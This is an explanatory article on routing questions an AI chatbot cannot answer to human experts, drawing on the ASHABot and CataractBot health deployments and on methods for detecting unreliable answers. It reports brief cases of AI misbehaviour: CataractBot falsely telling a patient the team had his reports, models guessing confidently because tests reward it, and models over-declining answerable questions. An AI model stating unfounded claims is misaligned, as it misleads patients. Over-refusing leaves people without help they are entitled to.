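# Human fallback for AI assistants: sending unanswerable questions to experts and combining their replies

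## What a human fallback does and where the idea comes from

A human fallback sends a question to a person when an AI assistant does not answer it itself. In the simplest form, the assistant connects the asker to a member of staff and leaves the conversation. In more elaborate versions, the assistant sends the question to one or more people who may know the answer, turns their replies into a single answer and passes it back to the asker. Human fallbacks make most sense where a wrong answer could do harm and the people who could give a right one are few or busy.

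*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Rajasthan, in north-western India, in which a community health worker asked a WhatsApp chatbot what precautions people should take when donating eyes. She was an ASHA (Accredited Social Health Activist), one of nearly a million who serve India's villages after three or four weeks of initial training. The chatbot, ASHABot, looks for answers in documents that doctors have approved. It found none, so it replied "I don't know" and sent the question to several auxiliary nurse midwives (ANMs), who have longer training and supervise ASHAs. One of them asked a doctor at the local hospital, then wrote back that the donation must be complete within four hours of death.

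ASHABot is then designed to wait for at least three relevant replies, write up the answer that most of the nurses gave, and send it to the ASHA. Ramjee and colleagues quote the nurse's reply but do not report whether enough other nurses replied for the ASHA to receive a combined answer. The only precaution the quoted reply mentions is timing, which is some reason to want the other nurses' replies as well.

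GPT-4 writes ASHABot's answers. It is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce plausible next words. It can answer almost any question fluently, but it can state an invented dosage as fluently as a real one. The usual precaution is to make the model answer from a knowledge base, a set of documents that someone responsible has approved for the purpose. Software searches the documents for passages close to the question and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. ASHABot's knowledge base started with the seven-part ASHA training module and grew to about 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*.

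When the passages do not contain an answer, the assistant can decline to give one, which researchers call abstention. It can also pass the question to a person or another system, which is called deferral. If it abstains without deferring, the asker still has no answer. Whoever receives the question is called the "expert", whatever their qualifications. An ANM, for example, has 18 months of training and no professional degree. She is the expert because ASHABot sends her questions, and she may know no more than the ASHA does about a given one.

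### How much of the traffic a person sees

With verification, the assistant drafts every answer and an expert confirms or corrects it. For example, CataractBot, a chatbot for cataract surgery patients in India, gives patients an instant answer from curated documents and an expert-verified one later. Ramjee and colleagues reason that one doctor per question is enough in a hospital because doctors have long medical training.

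ASHABot adapts the same software for ASHAs, but changes how many experts it asks and which questions they receive. ANMs have less training than doctors, so ASHABot asks several of them and looks for agreement. ANMs are also overstretched, so they receive only the questions that the assistant could not answer from its documents. The asker and the experts never talk to each other directly, because the assistant relays their messages.

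In a pilot in the spring of 2024, field staff put 374 questions to ASHABot and marked the results. It abstained on 75 and answered 299, nine of them inaccurately. A relay would have passed the 75 to nurses but let the nine wrong answers through, because nothing about them triggered a request for help. Verification would have given someone the chance to catch the nine, but only by reading all 299 drafts. That may be worthwhile where each error is dangerous and qualified people have the time. Where staff are stretched and many questions are routine, checking would soon use up the hours the assistant was supposed to save. A relay is then more realistic, provided that the assistant's unsupervised answers are good enough to send out.

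A relay also hides people from each other. Some ASHAs had stopped taking simple questions to their supervisors after being scolded for not knowing the basics, and they valued a channel where nobody would judge them. But the nurses could not ask for more details. One nurse did not answer a question about how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because the answer depends on the pregnancy, and a high-risk case may call for bed rest. Others received questions about a dosage without being told whether the patient was the mother or the newborn. The nurses preferred to answer ASHAs' questions in person, where they could follow up.

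Questions of that sort suit a live handoff, familiar from customer service, in which the assistant connects the asker directly to a person. A Microsoft patent, Huet, Kay and colleagues (2011), *Methods and apparatus for use in computer-to-human escalation*, covers a conversational agent that passes the user to a live agent when the exchange meets preset criteria. Abu-Rasheed, Abdulsalam and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Student Decisions on Learning Recommendations*, built a chatbot for students who want to know why a learning platform has recommended certain courses. If the chatbot still cannot understand the question after three requests to rephrase it, it suggests a human mentor, and a student can also ask for one at any time. Once a mentor accepts, a group chat opens with the student, mentor and chatbot, and either person can still put questions to the chatbot.

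Their trial had nine participants, and one of the researchers played the mentor, so it shows little more than that the mechanism runs. Participants gave lower marks to the two scenarios in which the chatbot was supposed to withhold an answer than to those in which it could answer. The drawback of a handoff is that both people have to be available at the same time. An ASHA with a question at night can send it through a relay and get the reply later, but a handoff works only if a nurse is awake.

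### From Answer Garden to Jennifer

The idea of a human fallback predates language models. In 1990, Mark Ackerman and Thomas Malone described Answer Garden, a system to help an organisation retain what its members know. Users clicked through a branching tree of diagnostic questions to look for a stored answer. If the answer was missing, the user typed the question, and the software sent it without the asker's name to a suitable human expert. The expert replied by email and, if the question was common, could add it and the answer to the database. Users and experts both had a selfish reason to take part, since users got answers and experts no longer had to keep answering the same questions.

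The anonymity addressed a known problem. Earlier research had found that engineers often went to the most accessible source of technical information instead of the best one, because asking a colleague meant admitting ignorance. *Augmenting the Organizational Memory* (Ackerman, 1994) reports a test of the system with a research group at MIT and an evening programming class at Harvard, on questions about the X Window System, a framework for programming graphical displays. Thirty-five people used it 194 times. They wrote to an expert in 53% of those sessions, sending 121 messages in all. The database held only about 225 questions and answers on a subject that could generate thousands, so the system relied heavily on experts from the start.

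Users cared about speed and did not mind whether an answer came from the database or from a person. People who could not get the information quickly gave 83% of the unfavourable ratings. Five of the seven experts feared that questions would swamp them, and the group won the right to refuse. Some used that right for almost half of the study, although no outside expert ever received more than two questions a week. Four experts wrote long, formal replies, partly because they saw each one as a public sample of their competence. About a third of the users complained that the material or the explanations were too advanced or too elementary. Ackerman came to doubt his assumption that the best person to answer is always an expert.

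*Answer Garden 2* (Ackerman and McDonald, 1996) rebuilt the system around collaborative help. It was based on the premise that everyone knows something, and that people close to the asker understand the local circumstances and may explain better than a specialist. A question went first to people nearby, and the software sent it in steps to larger groups or to paid consultants only if none of them could help (Ackerman, Dachtera and colleagues, 2013, *Sharing Knowledge and Expertise*).

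Aardvark, a question-and-answer service that opened to the public in a test version in 2009, took the same preference for nearby people and turned it into a formula. Horowitz and Kamvar (2010), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine*, score each candidate answerer i for a question q from asker j as

s(i, j, q) = p(i | j) × Σₜ p(i | t) · p(t | q)

For each topic t, the sum multiplies the probability that the question is about t by a score for how well person i fits t, so it measures how likely i is to know the answer. The factor in front, p(i | j), is the chance that i will satisfy j whatever the subject, which Aardvark estimated from shared friends, similar profiles and similar writing habits. Because the two parts multiply, a well-informed stranger can rank below a less informed friend of a friend. For example, a stranger who scores 0.4 on topic and 0.1 on connection would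 get 0.04, while a friend of a friend who scores 0.2 and 0.3 would get 0.06 and be asked first. Aardvark also moved people up the list if they were online and had not recently had a request, and anyone could decline a question without the asker finding out.

In the month to 20 October 2009, 87.7% of Aardvark questions got at least one answer and 57.2% got their first within ten minutes; the median wait was 6 minutes 37 seconds. Askers rated 76% of the answers from within their own social network as good, against 68% of those from outside it. Horowitz and Kamvar also had 200 users try their own Aardvark questions on Google. Aardvark gave a satisfactory answer to 71.5% of the questions and Google to 70.5%, but users scored Aardvark's answers higher, at 3.93 out of 5 against 3.07. Horowitz and Kamvar acknowledge that the sample favoured Aardvark, since people had chosen to send those questions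 there. Nearly two-thirds of a sample of Aardvark questions had a subjective side, such as where to take a date or which camera to buy. People enjoy answering questions like these, so the reply rate is weak evidence of what a busy nurse will do with a question about medicine, where a careless answer could hurt someone.

*Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes Jennifer, a chatbot the team launched in March 2020 to answer questions about COVID-19. Over six months, they recruited 159 scientists and professionals to write and check its answers. Jennifer answered a question by matching it to one that already had an approved answer. Administrators regularly exported the questions that had no match. A curator researched each one, a helper checked the result, a tester tried it out and an administrator gave final approval.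 In six months Jennifer received 2,982 questions and answered 76% of them, and the team wrote more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs. The new answers were added to the chatbot for later users but were not sent to the people who had originally asked, which is the main difference from a relay.

Several volunteers told Xiao and colleagues in interviews that the entries were hard to keep current. Case counts, lockdown rules and the science kept changing, and most of the volunteers were active only in the first three months. A language model can do much of this work. It can write an answer from a handbook that nobody has split into question-and-answer pairs, and it can merge several nurses' messages into one, but it does not help persuade nurses to reply.

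### Why stronger models do not remove the need

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and the eye-donation question probably wouldn't need a nurse today. Even GPT-4 could very likely have said something sensible about it, but ASHABot abstained because its designers had confined it to approved documents. A better model with a looser rule would spare the nurses many such questions, and so would more documents. Before the launch, Khushi Baby, the Indian charity that ran ASHABot with Microsoft's researchers, collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The assistant failed on 76 of them, mostly because of gaps in the knowledge base, so the team added documents on the missing topics.

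Other questions are harder to eliminate. One ASHA asked three times for a list of the hospitals that offered free treatment under a government scheme, and she sent her patients to the two hospitals she already knew. General medical knowledge doesn't include such a list. Until someone compiles it and keeps it up to date, the quickest source is a person who works in the district. The question about walking in pregnancy depends on one woman's medical history. A stronger model with access to her records might answer it well, but a distant nurse without them does no better than the chatbot. Questions that depend on personal records should therefore go to someone who can see the records or talk to the patient, rather than to whoever is free.

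Some questions need a person with the authority to answer them, however accurate the model becomes. Three of the nine wrong answers in ASHABot's pilot arose from discrepancies in the government-approved documents themselves, over dosages for example. A model can spot such a contradiction, and a good one may guess correctly which figure is newer, but choosing the figure that health workers across a district will follow is an official act. In the pilot, the team settled the matter by adding answers that doctors had verified. An assistant also has no authority to make decisions that belong to the treating doctor, even though it may be right about them more often than the doctor is.

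### The work in order

In a relay fallback, the assistant first has to detect that it cannot answer a question reliably. Its builders must also have chosen a deferral threshold, the estimated chance of error above which a question goes to a person. A threshold that is too low causes over-escalation, where people receive questions the assistant could have handled, and one that is too high causes under-escalation, where the assistant keeps questions that it gets wrong.

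Then someone has to choose whom to ask, and get replies while the asker can still use them. Once a minimum number of relevant replies (the quorum) has come in, the assistant combines them into one consensus answer and returns it, ideally with a label giving its source. If the question is likely to come up again, somebody competent decides whether the answer is fit to save in the knowledge base. An institution has to settle who is responsible if the four-hour limit for an eye donation turns out to be wrong: the nurse who sent it, the doctor she consulted, or the organisation that runs the chatbot. It also has to measure whether askers ended up better off than if the assistant had just said "I don't know" and given them a supervisor's phone number.

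## Two deployments compared: ASHABot and CataractBot

ASHABot and CataractBot both run on Build Your Own expert Bot, an open-source framework that Microsoft researchers wrote for chatbots backed by experts, but their experts behaved very differently in field use. At an eye hospital in Bangalore, doctors and patient coordinators checked 91.71% of the answers CataractBot sent them, in 160 minutes on average. In Salumbar, a rural district of Rajasthan, ASHABot sent ANMs 264 questions it could not answer and combined their replies into answers to 19 of them.

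### The trial in Salumbar

Ramjee and colleagues ran the ASHABot trial for 107 days between May and August 2024. A field worker from Khushi Baby, which already worked in the area, recruited 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs. An ASHA there works about six hours a day and visits around ten households. One or two ANMs run the clinic for four or five villages, and an ASHA typically sees her ANM once a week. The field worker trained the participants in small groups for about 15 minutes and kept in touch by phone throughout. Participants were unpaid, though Khushi Baby covered their mobile data costs under another project.

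An ASHA can type a question, record it, or tap one of the follow-up questions that ASHABot suggests. GPT-4 writes the reply from the approved documents, and the bot consults the ANMs only when that reply is "I don't know." If an ASHA doubts an answer, the bot does not automatically consult them; ASHAs were told in training to report mistakes and consult their ANM themselves. Before the launch, two doctors on the research team scored samples of the automatic answers for accuracy, giving 93.65% on 63 answers and 85% on 100.

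When ASHABot answers "I don't know", it messages ANMs to ask whether they will take the question. An ANM who says yes receives it, along with the original recording if the ASHA spoke it, and can reply by text or voice. If fewer than three relevant replies come in, or the vote among them is tied, the system is supposed to forward the question to more ANMs.

### From 264 questions to 19 answers

The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. One ASHA sent 555 of them and two sent none. More than half of the messages (1,040) were follow-up questions that the software suggested and the ASHAs tapped. ASHABot classified 1,612 messages as clinical questions and 72 as small talk, and the other 77 were lost to a bug.

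| Step in ASHABot's trial | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions from ASHAs | 1,612 | |
| "I don't know" replies | 264 | 16.4% of clinical questions |
| Prompts to ANMs | 6,915 | about 26 per "I don't know" |
| Prompts that ANMs accepted | 1,491 | 21.6% of prompts |
| Messages that ANMs sent back | 788 | 11.4% of prompts |
| Consensus answers | 19 | 7.2% of "I don't know" replies |

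One consensus answer therefore took about 364 prompts, 78 acceptances and 41 messages from ANMs. Each ANM received about 461 prompts, a little over four a day, with almost no variation between them. Since ASHABot sent 26 prompts for every unanswered question and there were only 15 ANMs, it must have asked many of them about the same question more than once. The plan was to bring in further ANMs when replies ran short, but there were none left to ask.

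Most of the loss came before the nurses had read anything. They received a question only after accepting a prompt, so its difficulty can't explain why they did not accept 78% of the prompts. Lack of time is a likelier reason, and most of the ANMs told interviewers that they had no incentive, financial or otherwise, to take part. They sent back roughly one message for every two prompts they accepted. At this stage the question itself mattered, because some questions lacked necessary details or contained transcription errors, and most ANMs who did not know an answer ignored the question rather than say so. These explanations may be incomplete, though, because Ramjee and colleagues interviewed only ANMs who had answered at least two questions. That left out five of the fifteen, who would have had the most to say about not answering.

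Replies were less scarce than the 19 answers suggest. Spread evenly, 788 messages would have given each question 2.98 replies, just short of three. Ramjee and colleagues report a lower average, 2.28 replies per question with a standard deviation of 1.76, and do not explain the difference; perhaps some messages did not count as replies. Even the lower figure implies that most questions drew at least one reply, provided that the average covers all 264. For any set of counts that cannot fall below zero, the share above zero is at least

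mean² / (mean² + standard deviation²) = 2.28² / (2.28² + 1.76²) ≈ 0.63

so at least 63% of the questions, or about 165, got a reply from somebody. The system rarely got three nurses who agreed. One very keen ANM, who had asked a doctor about eye donation, sent 244 messages by herself, nearly enough for one per question, but she could supply only one of the three voices that a consensus needed. Three other ANMs sent nothing at all.

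An ANM took 30.75 hours on average to reply (SD 66.46), and a consensus answer took 58.59 hours (SD 99.18). Standard deviations this much larger than the averages indicate that a few very late replies pulled the averages up, so the typical reply probably came a good deal sooner. Ramjee and colleagues give no median, so the size of the difference is unknown. The ANMs sent 37.9% of their replies before 9 a.m. and none after 5 p.m., so a question asked in the evening had to wait until at least the next day. The 58.59-hour average covers only the 19 questions that got a consensus answer, and the other 245 never got one.

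The ASHAs often overlooked consensus answers, and had usually found out some other way by the time one arrived. Their response to the delay depended on how urgent the question was. One ASHA worried that she had given infants too much iron syrup, because it is hard to measure a dose while a baby waves its hands. She asked a community health officer, a nursing graduate who supervises ANMs, and learned that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Others relied on what they already knew and tried the chatbot again later. ASHAs tended to drop questions they had asked only out of curiosity. One who practises yoga wanted to know how much exercise suits a pregnant woman, got no answer and looked no further.

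To its users, ASHABot was mostly a chatbot that answered from approved documents. GPT-4 wrote 1,348 answers on its own, and the relay contributed 19. ASHAs seemed content with the automatic answers. A fifth of these came with a poll asking whether the answer was helpful, and 95.7% of the responses were "Yes", although users who like a tool are more likely to answer its polls.

### CataractBot at a hospital in Bangalore

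*CataractBot* (2024) reports a first deployment with 55 participants, studied mainly through interviews. The larger study, *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024), followed CataractBot for 24 weeks, from December 2023 to May 2024, at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore.

Patients who opt for surgery there meet a patient coordinator, who schedules the operation and explains how to prepare. At the end of the meeting, the coordinator offered CataractBot to adults who spoke one of its five languages and whose surgeon was taking part. The patient's attendant, usually a relative, could also join. Staff signed up 550 people, of whom 318 (154 patients and 164 attendants) sent at least one message.

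CataractBot first classifies each message as a medical question, a logistical question (about appointments or insurance, for example) or small talk. It replies to questions in about nine seconds, either with an answer from hospital-approved documents, marked as not yet checked, or with "I don't know". Either way, it then sends medical questions and its replies to the surgeon who will operate on the patient, and logistical ones to a coordinator. The surgeon also receives the patient's demographic details and is asked whether the answer is accurate and complete.

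If the surgeon taps "Yes", the bot tells the patient that the answer is verified. If the surgeon taps "No", the bot asks the patient to wait, and the surgeon types a correction, which can be very rough. In the Microsoft Research talk *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, Ho and Jain give the example of a patient who asks when it is safe to wash their hair after the operation. The surgeon can type an abbreviation for "two weeks", and the patient gets a complete, polite sentence. A third button passes the question to a coordinator. Doctors used it 99 times, and in a sample that one of the researchers checked, they were passing on simple medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery.

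If the surgeon has not responded after three hours, the system sends the question to a second doctor as well. After six hours without a verdict, it reminds both doctors, and at 8 am, noon and 4 pm it sends them a list of everything pending for more than six hours. The same arrangement applies to the coordinators.

Participants sent 1,992 messages, of which 1,268 were medical questions and 529 logistical. Replies to these 1,797 questions went to five doctors and two coordinators over the 24 weeks. The experts took 160.06 minutes on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 134.74. Rejected answers took hardly longer than approved ones (163 minutes against 159), and experts sent corrections an average of 1.59 minutes after tapping "No". Nearly all of the delay was therefore the wait for an expert to look at the message.

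The average of under three hours makes the arrangement of one surgeon per patient look a little better than it was. Sachdeva and colleagues report that 51.74% of medical questions and 69.00% of logistical ones were passed to the second person, so the patient's own surgeon missed the three-hour limit on about half of the medical questions. The study does not report how often each doctor eventually answered, but the wait would presumably have been longer without the second doctor and the reminders.

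The experts ignored 1.26% of the medical questions and 25.14% of the logistical ones. Most of the ignored logistical questions came on the day before surgery, when patients and attendants repeatedly asked what time to arrive. CataractBot had no access to the schedule and could only reply "I don't know". The hospital was meant to phone attendants that day to confirm the time, so many of those asking probably got their answer by phone, and a coordinator who expected this had some excuse for ignoring the message.

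Some figures changed when the study was published in a journal. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*, report that experts approved 75.0% of answers, compared with 75.96% in the second version of the preprint. They also count 131 ignored questions (0.6% of the medical and 23.3% of the logistical ones), whereas the preprint's percentages work out to 149. The difference of 18 matches the number of answers that, according to the preprint, an expert marked as wrong and never corrected. The preprint's count better reflects what patients experienced, because in those 18 cases they learned that their answer was wrong but never received a correction.

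### Why the nurses replied less than the hospital staff

The two studies differ in their askers, subject, experts and measure of success, and neither had a control group. Because they were not designed as a controlled comparison, we can only propose reasons for the gap and check them against the detailed counts.

| | ASHABot | CataractBot |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | 20 ASHAs | 318 patients and attendants |
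| Who answers | 15 ANMs, as a pool | 5 doctors and 2 coordinators, by name |
| What reaches them | Questions the assistant could not answer | Every medical and logistical reply |
| Their task | Write an answer | Approve a draft or correct it |
| Responses needed | Three that agree | One |
| If nobody responds | More prompts to ANMs | Second person after three hours, reminders after six |
| Questions sent | 264 | 1,797 |
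| Questions resolved | 19 (7.2%) | 1,648 (91.7%) |
| Average time | 58.59 hours to a consensus answer | 160 minutes to a verdict |

The resolution rates of 7.2% for ASHABot and 91.7% for CataractBot make the gap look larger than it is, because most CataractBot replies came with a draft that the expert could approve with a tap. The closest match to ASHABot's 264 questions is the 241 to which CataractBot replied "I don't know", leaving the expert no draft answer to approve. According to the journal version, experts marked 145 of these replies "No", the step that leads to a correction. They tapped "Yes" on 48, which left the patient with a verified "I don't know", and ignored the other 48. Even if all 18 missing corrections belonged to this group, 127 questions (53%) got a written response. Some of those responses only asked the patient to explain the question, and CataractBot could not support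 that back-and-forth, so fewer patients got a real answer than got a written response.

The quorum looks like the main reason for the gap between the two deployments. CataractBot needs only one expert response to settle a question, and experts responded to between 53% and 60% of the questions that the assistant could not answer. In ASHABot, at least one nurse probably replied to 63% or more of such questions. The nurses took far longer and needed far more prompting, but as a group they may have replied to as large a share of the questions as the hospital staff did. Most of their replies did not lead to a final answer because ASHABot required three nurses to agree. Accepting a single nurse's answer would have been faster but riskier.

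Having a named expert probably helps too. A surgeon who gets a question about their own patient can't assume someone else will answer it, and will see the patient in the operating theatre anyway. Each ANM was one of fifteen and replied anonymously, possibly to an ASHA from another village. But the coordinators were just as easy to identify as the surgeons, and they ignored a quarter of the logistical questions. Many of those questions were repeats, and most came in a rush on one day. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest a further reason, which is that corrections to answers about a single patient could not go into the knowledge base, so writing them did not reduce the experts' later work.

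Experts evidently respond more often when they can approve a draft by tapping a button than when they have to write an answer from scratch. CataractBot's coordinators ignored 19.2% of questions when the bot supplied a proper draft and 36.6% when it supplied only "I don't know". For the doctors, the figures were 0.4% and 2.5%. However, the questions without a draft were also more likely to need a patient's records, which makes them harder in other ways. The doctors still responded to 115 of the 118 medical questions without a draft, so the effort of writing can't be the whole explanation for why the nurses didn't reply.

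The experts' workload also differed. A CataractBot doctor received a little over two requests a day on average, counting escalations to a second doctor but not reminders, while an ANM received more than four. The second doctor received more than the average. Three-quarters of the CataractBot experts' verdicts took a single tap. ANMs received their prompts on top of a full day at the clinic, and in return got a standard thank-you message, even when they had written "I don't know". The doctors were busy too, but the hospital had built the checking into the care of their existing patients.

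### What has happened since

Later figures from Microsoft Research show both systems in much wider use. Mohit Jain, a researcher on both chatbots, reports in his slides (Jain, *DILBot*) that more than 1,800 patients and attendants have used CataractBot and asked more than 7,500 questions, with at least 18 experts at hospitals in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Jaipur. He also reports that experts now approve more than 90% of its answers, compared with 75.0% in the study. The largest totals come from a talk by Ho and Jain, who report more than 3,000 patients, 10,000 questions and 20 doctors. Microsoft Research's *HealthBots* (2023) page, which the lab has kept updated into 2026, also lists two sister systems, for patients with cancer and with diabetic retinopathy. These sources give no updated figures for how long experts take to reply or how many questions they ignore.

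ASHABot has grown faster. Microsoft once counted 869 ASHAs and 24,000 messages, all in the Udaipur district. Jain's slides list more than 2,750 ASHAs, 500 ANMs and 26,000 questions, and the talk gives more than 11,000 ASHAs and 50,000 questions in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra. Users have increased faster than questions. The trial's participants asked about 80 clinical questions each in three and a half months. The slides' totals work out to between nine and ten questions per ASHA since the start, and the talk's to fewer than five. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much each person uses the chatbot, because the totals are round numbers and many ASHAs may have joined shortly before the count.

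Other evidence supports this. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan about their work and their digital tools. Nineteen had heard of ASHA Saheli, ASHABot's name on WhatsApp, but none had used it in the past month, and several seemed to confuse it with another tool. Asked when she had last used it, one ASHA talked about how much work she had. Another said she couldn't afford to use WhatsApp to inform people. Twenty people from twelve villages can't represent 11,000, but the study is unlikely to be biased against ASHABot, since its team includes staff of both Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research.

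Neither organisation appears to have published a consensus rate for ASHABot since the trial. There is none in the slides, the talk or the HealthBots page, and Khushi Baby's home page gives no figures for ASHABot. Microsoft writes that the nurses' combined reply reaches the ASHA "within hours", but gives no count or average to compare with the trial's 58.59 hours. According to Jain, the software now asks ANMs in hourly waves and stops at the fourth hour. This limits the wait, but it also gives three nurses at most four hours to reply, when the average reply in the trial took more than thirty hours. There are also more ASHAs per ANM, about 5.5 in Jain's figures compared with 1.3 in the trial.

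## Recognising a question the assistant should not answer

When ASHABot forwards a question unnecessarily, it takes up time a nurse could spend on another, and when it sends a wrong answer, it may do harm. Detection methods are meant to avoid both errors by estimating how likely an answer is to be right, using either the documents or the model's behaviour. None of them can directly check whether the answer is true.

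### Checking the documents

In both ASHABot and CataractBot, the model may answer only from the passages the search retrieves, and must otherwise return a standard "I don't know". This rule needs only a few words of instructions and no extra computing. But it only tests whether the model finds an answer in those passages, and the knowledge base may contain one elsewhere. If an ASHA uses an everyday word for a symptom and the handbook uses the clinical term, the search may bring up the wrong page, and a nurse then gets a question whose answer is in the handbook.

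Models mostly obey an instruction to abstain, sometimes too strictly. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which this instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should not, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, still gave answers it should have withheld in 6% of cases and had particular trouble with contradictory documents.

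In the field, Sachdeva and colleagues found only five invented answers among CataractBot's replies to 1,992 messages. In one case, a patient wrote just "Reports?" and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the patient's test reports and would take every precaution, although it had no access to patients' files. The rule also does not address errors in the documents themselves, such as the conflicting dosages in ASHABot's pilot.

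A stricter version adds a sufficiency check. Before the assistant answers, a separate model call checks only whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. A passage can be relevant without being sufficient. For example, a page on how much iron syrup to give an infant is relevant to a question about giving too much, but it may not include what to do next. The check adds cost and delay to every question because it requires a second model call.

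Checking whether passages contain enough information to answer a question can fail when the question leaves out a relevant detail. A handbook page on exercise in pregnancy may seem to answer how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, but its advice may not apply if her pregnancy is high-risk. A checker given only the question and the page can't detect that.

### Checking the model's certainty

Developers can also instruct the model to state its confidence, for example "85% sure", or read off the probabilities it assigned to each word as it wrote. Both methods need almost no extra computation. The confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the answers marked 85% are right. A clinic can only check this by testing the model on questions whose answers the clinic already knows. A model that has thoroughly learned a false fact will give it a high confidence figure.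 Word probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. "Two weeks" and "fourteen days" share the probability between them, so each looks less certain than the answer they both express.

Semantic entropy gets round the phrasing problem by comparing meanings. The software puts the same question to the model several times, say ten, and allows some randomness in how it words each reply. Another model then groups the replies that mean the same thing. If pₖ is the share of replies in group k, the semantic entropy is

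H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If ten replies agree on a dose, the entropy is 0. If six give one dose, three give another and one gives a third, the entropy is about 0.90. Ten different doses give 2.30, the maximum for ten replies. A high value is a reason to send the question to a person.

The method needs ten answers instead of one, plus up to 45 comparisons between pairs. The software can generate the answers at the same time, so the cost increases more than the response time. The method measures consistency, so if the search keeps retrieving the same page with the same wrong dose, all ten answers will agree and the entropy will be 0. It can also wrongly flag questions with many good answers, such as what an anaemic woman should eat.

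Repeated sampling is more promising for detecting contradictory documents. After doctors gave different advice on when patients could wash their hair, CataractBot gave answers of "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10-14 days". Repeated sampling might have exposed the contradiction before a patient encountered it, if the search had retrieved both versions.

### Turning a score into a guarantee

Confidence and entropy are only scores, and somebody still has to decide which scores are good enough. Conformal calibration is a statistical procedure for choosing the cut-off so that errors stay below a limit the institution has picked. It needs n past questions on which experts have already judged the assistant's answers. For each possible cut-off, the software counts the wrong answers that the assistant would have sent out. It then picks the most permissive cut-off that satisfies

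(wrong answers sent + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The added 1s allow for the next question being one that the assistant gets wrong. If that question comes from the same mix as the past ones, the chance that the assistant will send out a wrong answer to it is at most α, however good or bad the score is.

ASHABot's pilot, for example, had 374 questions and nine wrong answers. The documents-only rule alone would have supported a limit of 10/375, or about 2.7%, on the rate of wrong answers. To guarantee 1%, the assistant could have let through only two of the nine. A score that separated right answers from wrong ones would have done this by withholding a few more answers. A score unrelated to correctness would have had to withhold about seven-ninths of the 299 answers, sending the nurses some 233 questions on top of the 75 they would have received anyway. The guarantee would hold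 with either score, but the poor one would take up more of the experts' time.

The guarantee holds only if the mix of questions stays the same. The pilot's questions came from field staff, and ASHAs may ask different ones. The clinic also has to calibrate again after changing the model or adding a batch of documents. For a limit of 1%, it needs at least 99 judged questions, even if the assistant makes no errors on them. The limit applies to the average over all questions, so an assistant could meet it by answering vaccination questions perfectly while often getting dosages wrong.

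### Why models guess

Developers can also train a model to abstain. One way is to ask it many questions, note which it gets wrong, and train it further with "I don't know" as the correct response to those. Another is to reward it for right answers, penalise it for wrong ones, and do neither when it abstains. Once trained, the model needs no extra computing to abstain. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't train it this way and has to accept how the developer trained it.

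The model may learn to decline more questions of every kind, including those it could answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models, mostly older open ones, on terms and entities that do not exist. When asked what one of these meant, the models made something up 33.4% of the time. When asked whether it existed, they were wrong only 16.2% of the time, so asking separately about existence seems like a simple safeguard. Results varied widely between models, from 73.3% for Gemma 3 to 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. But models that often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

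*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that a model's tendency to answer or decline matters apart from its knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.80% of the people and things in the test, but Llama gave false descriptions in 30.00% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined far more often. Some models declined too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which would have sent a large number to a human fallback.

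Models guess partly because of how developers score them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) builds on an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that common tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score, however small p is. Developers tune their models with these tests in mind, and overconfidence persists after training.

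A penalty for errors changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs λ points, a guess earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than nothing only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a nine-point penalty only above 90%. Such tests would change developers' incentives, so they would improve only models trained afterwards. A clinic using a current model still has to find out how often that model guesses.

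### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience was built to measure this. Its makers work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs independent tests of AI models. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

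incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gives a wrong answer in half of the cases where it fails to give the right one. It does not mean that half of its answers are wrong.

In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their highest settings. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model that ranks high for accuracy may still guess often, because the test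 scores accuracy and guessing separately.

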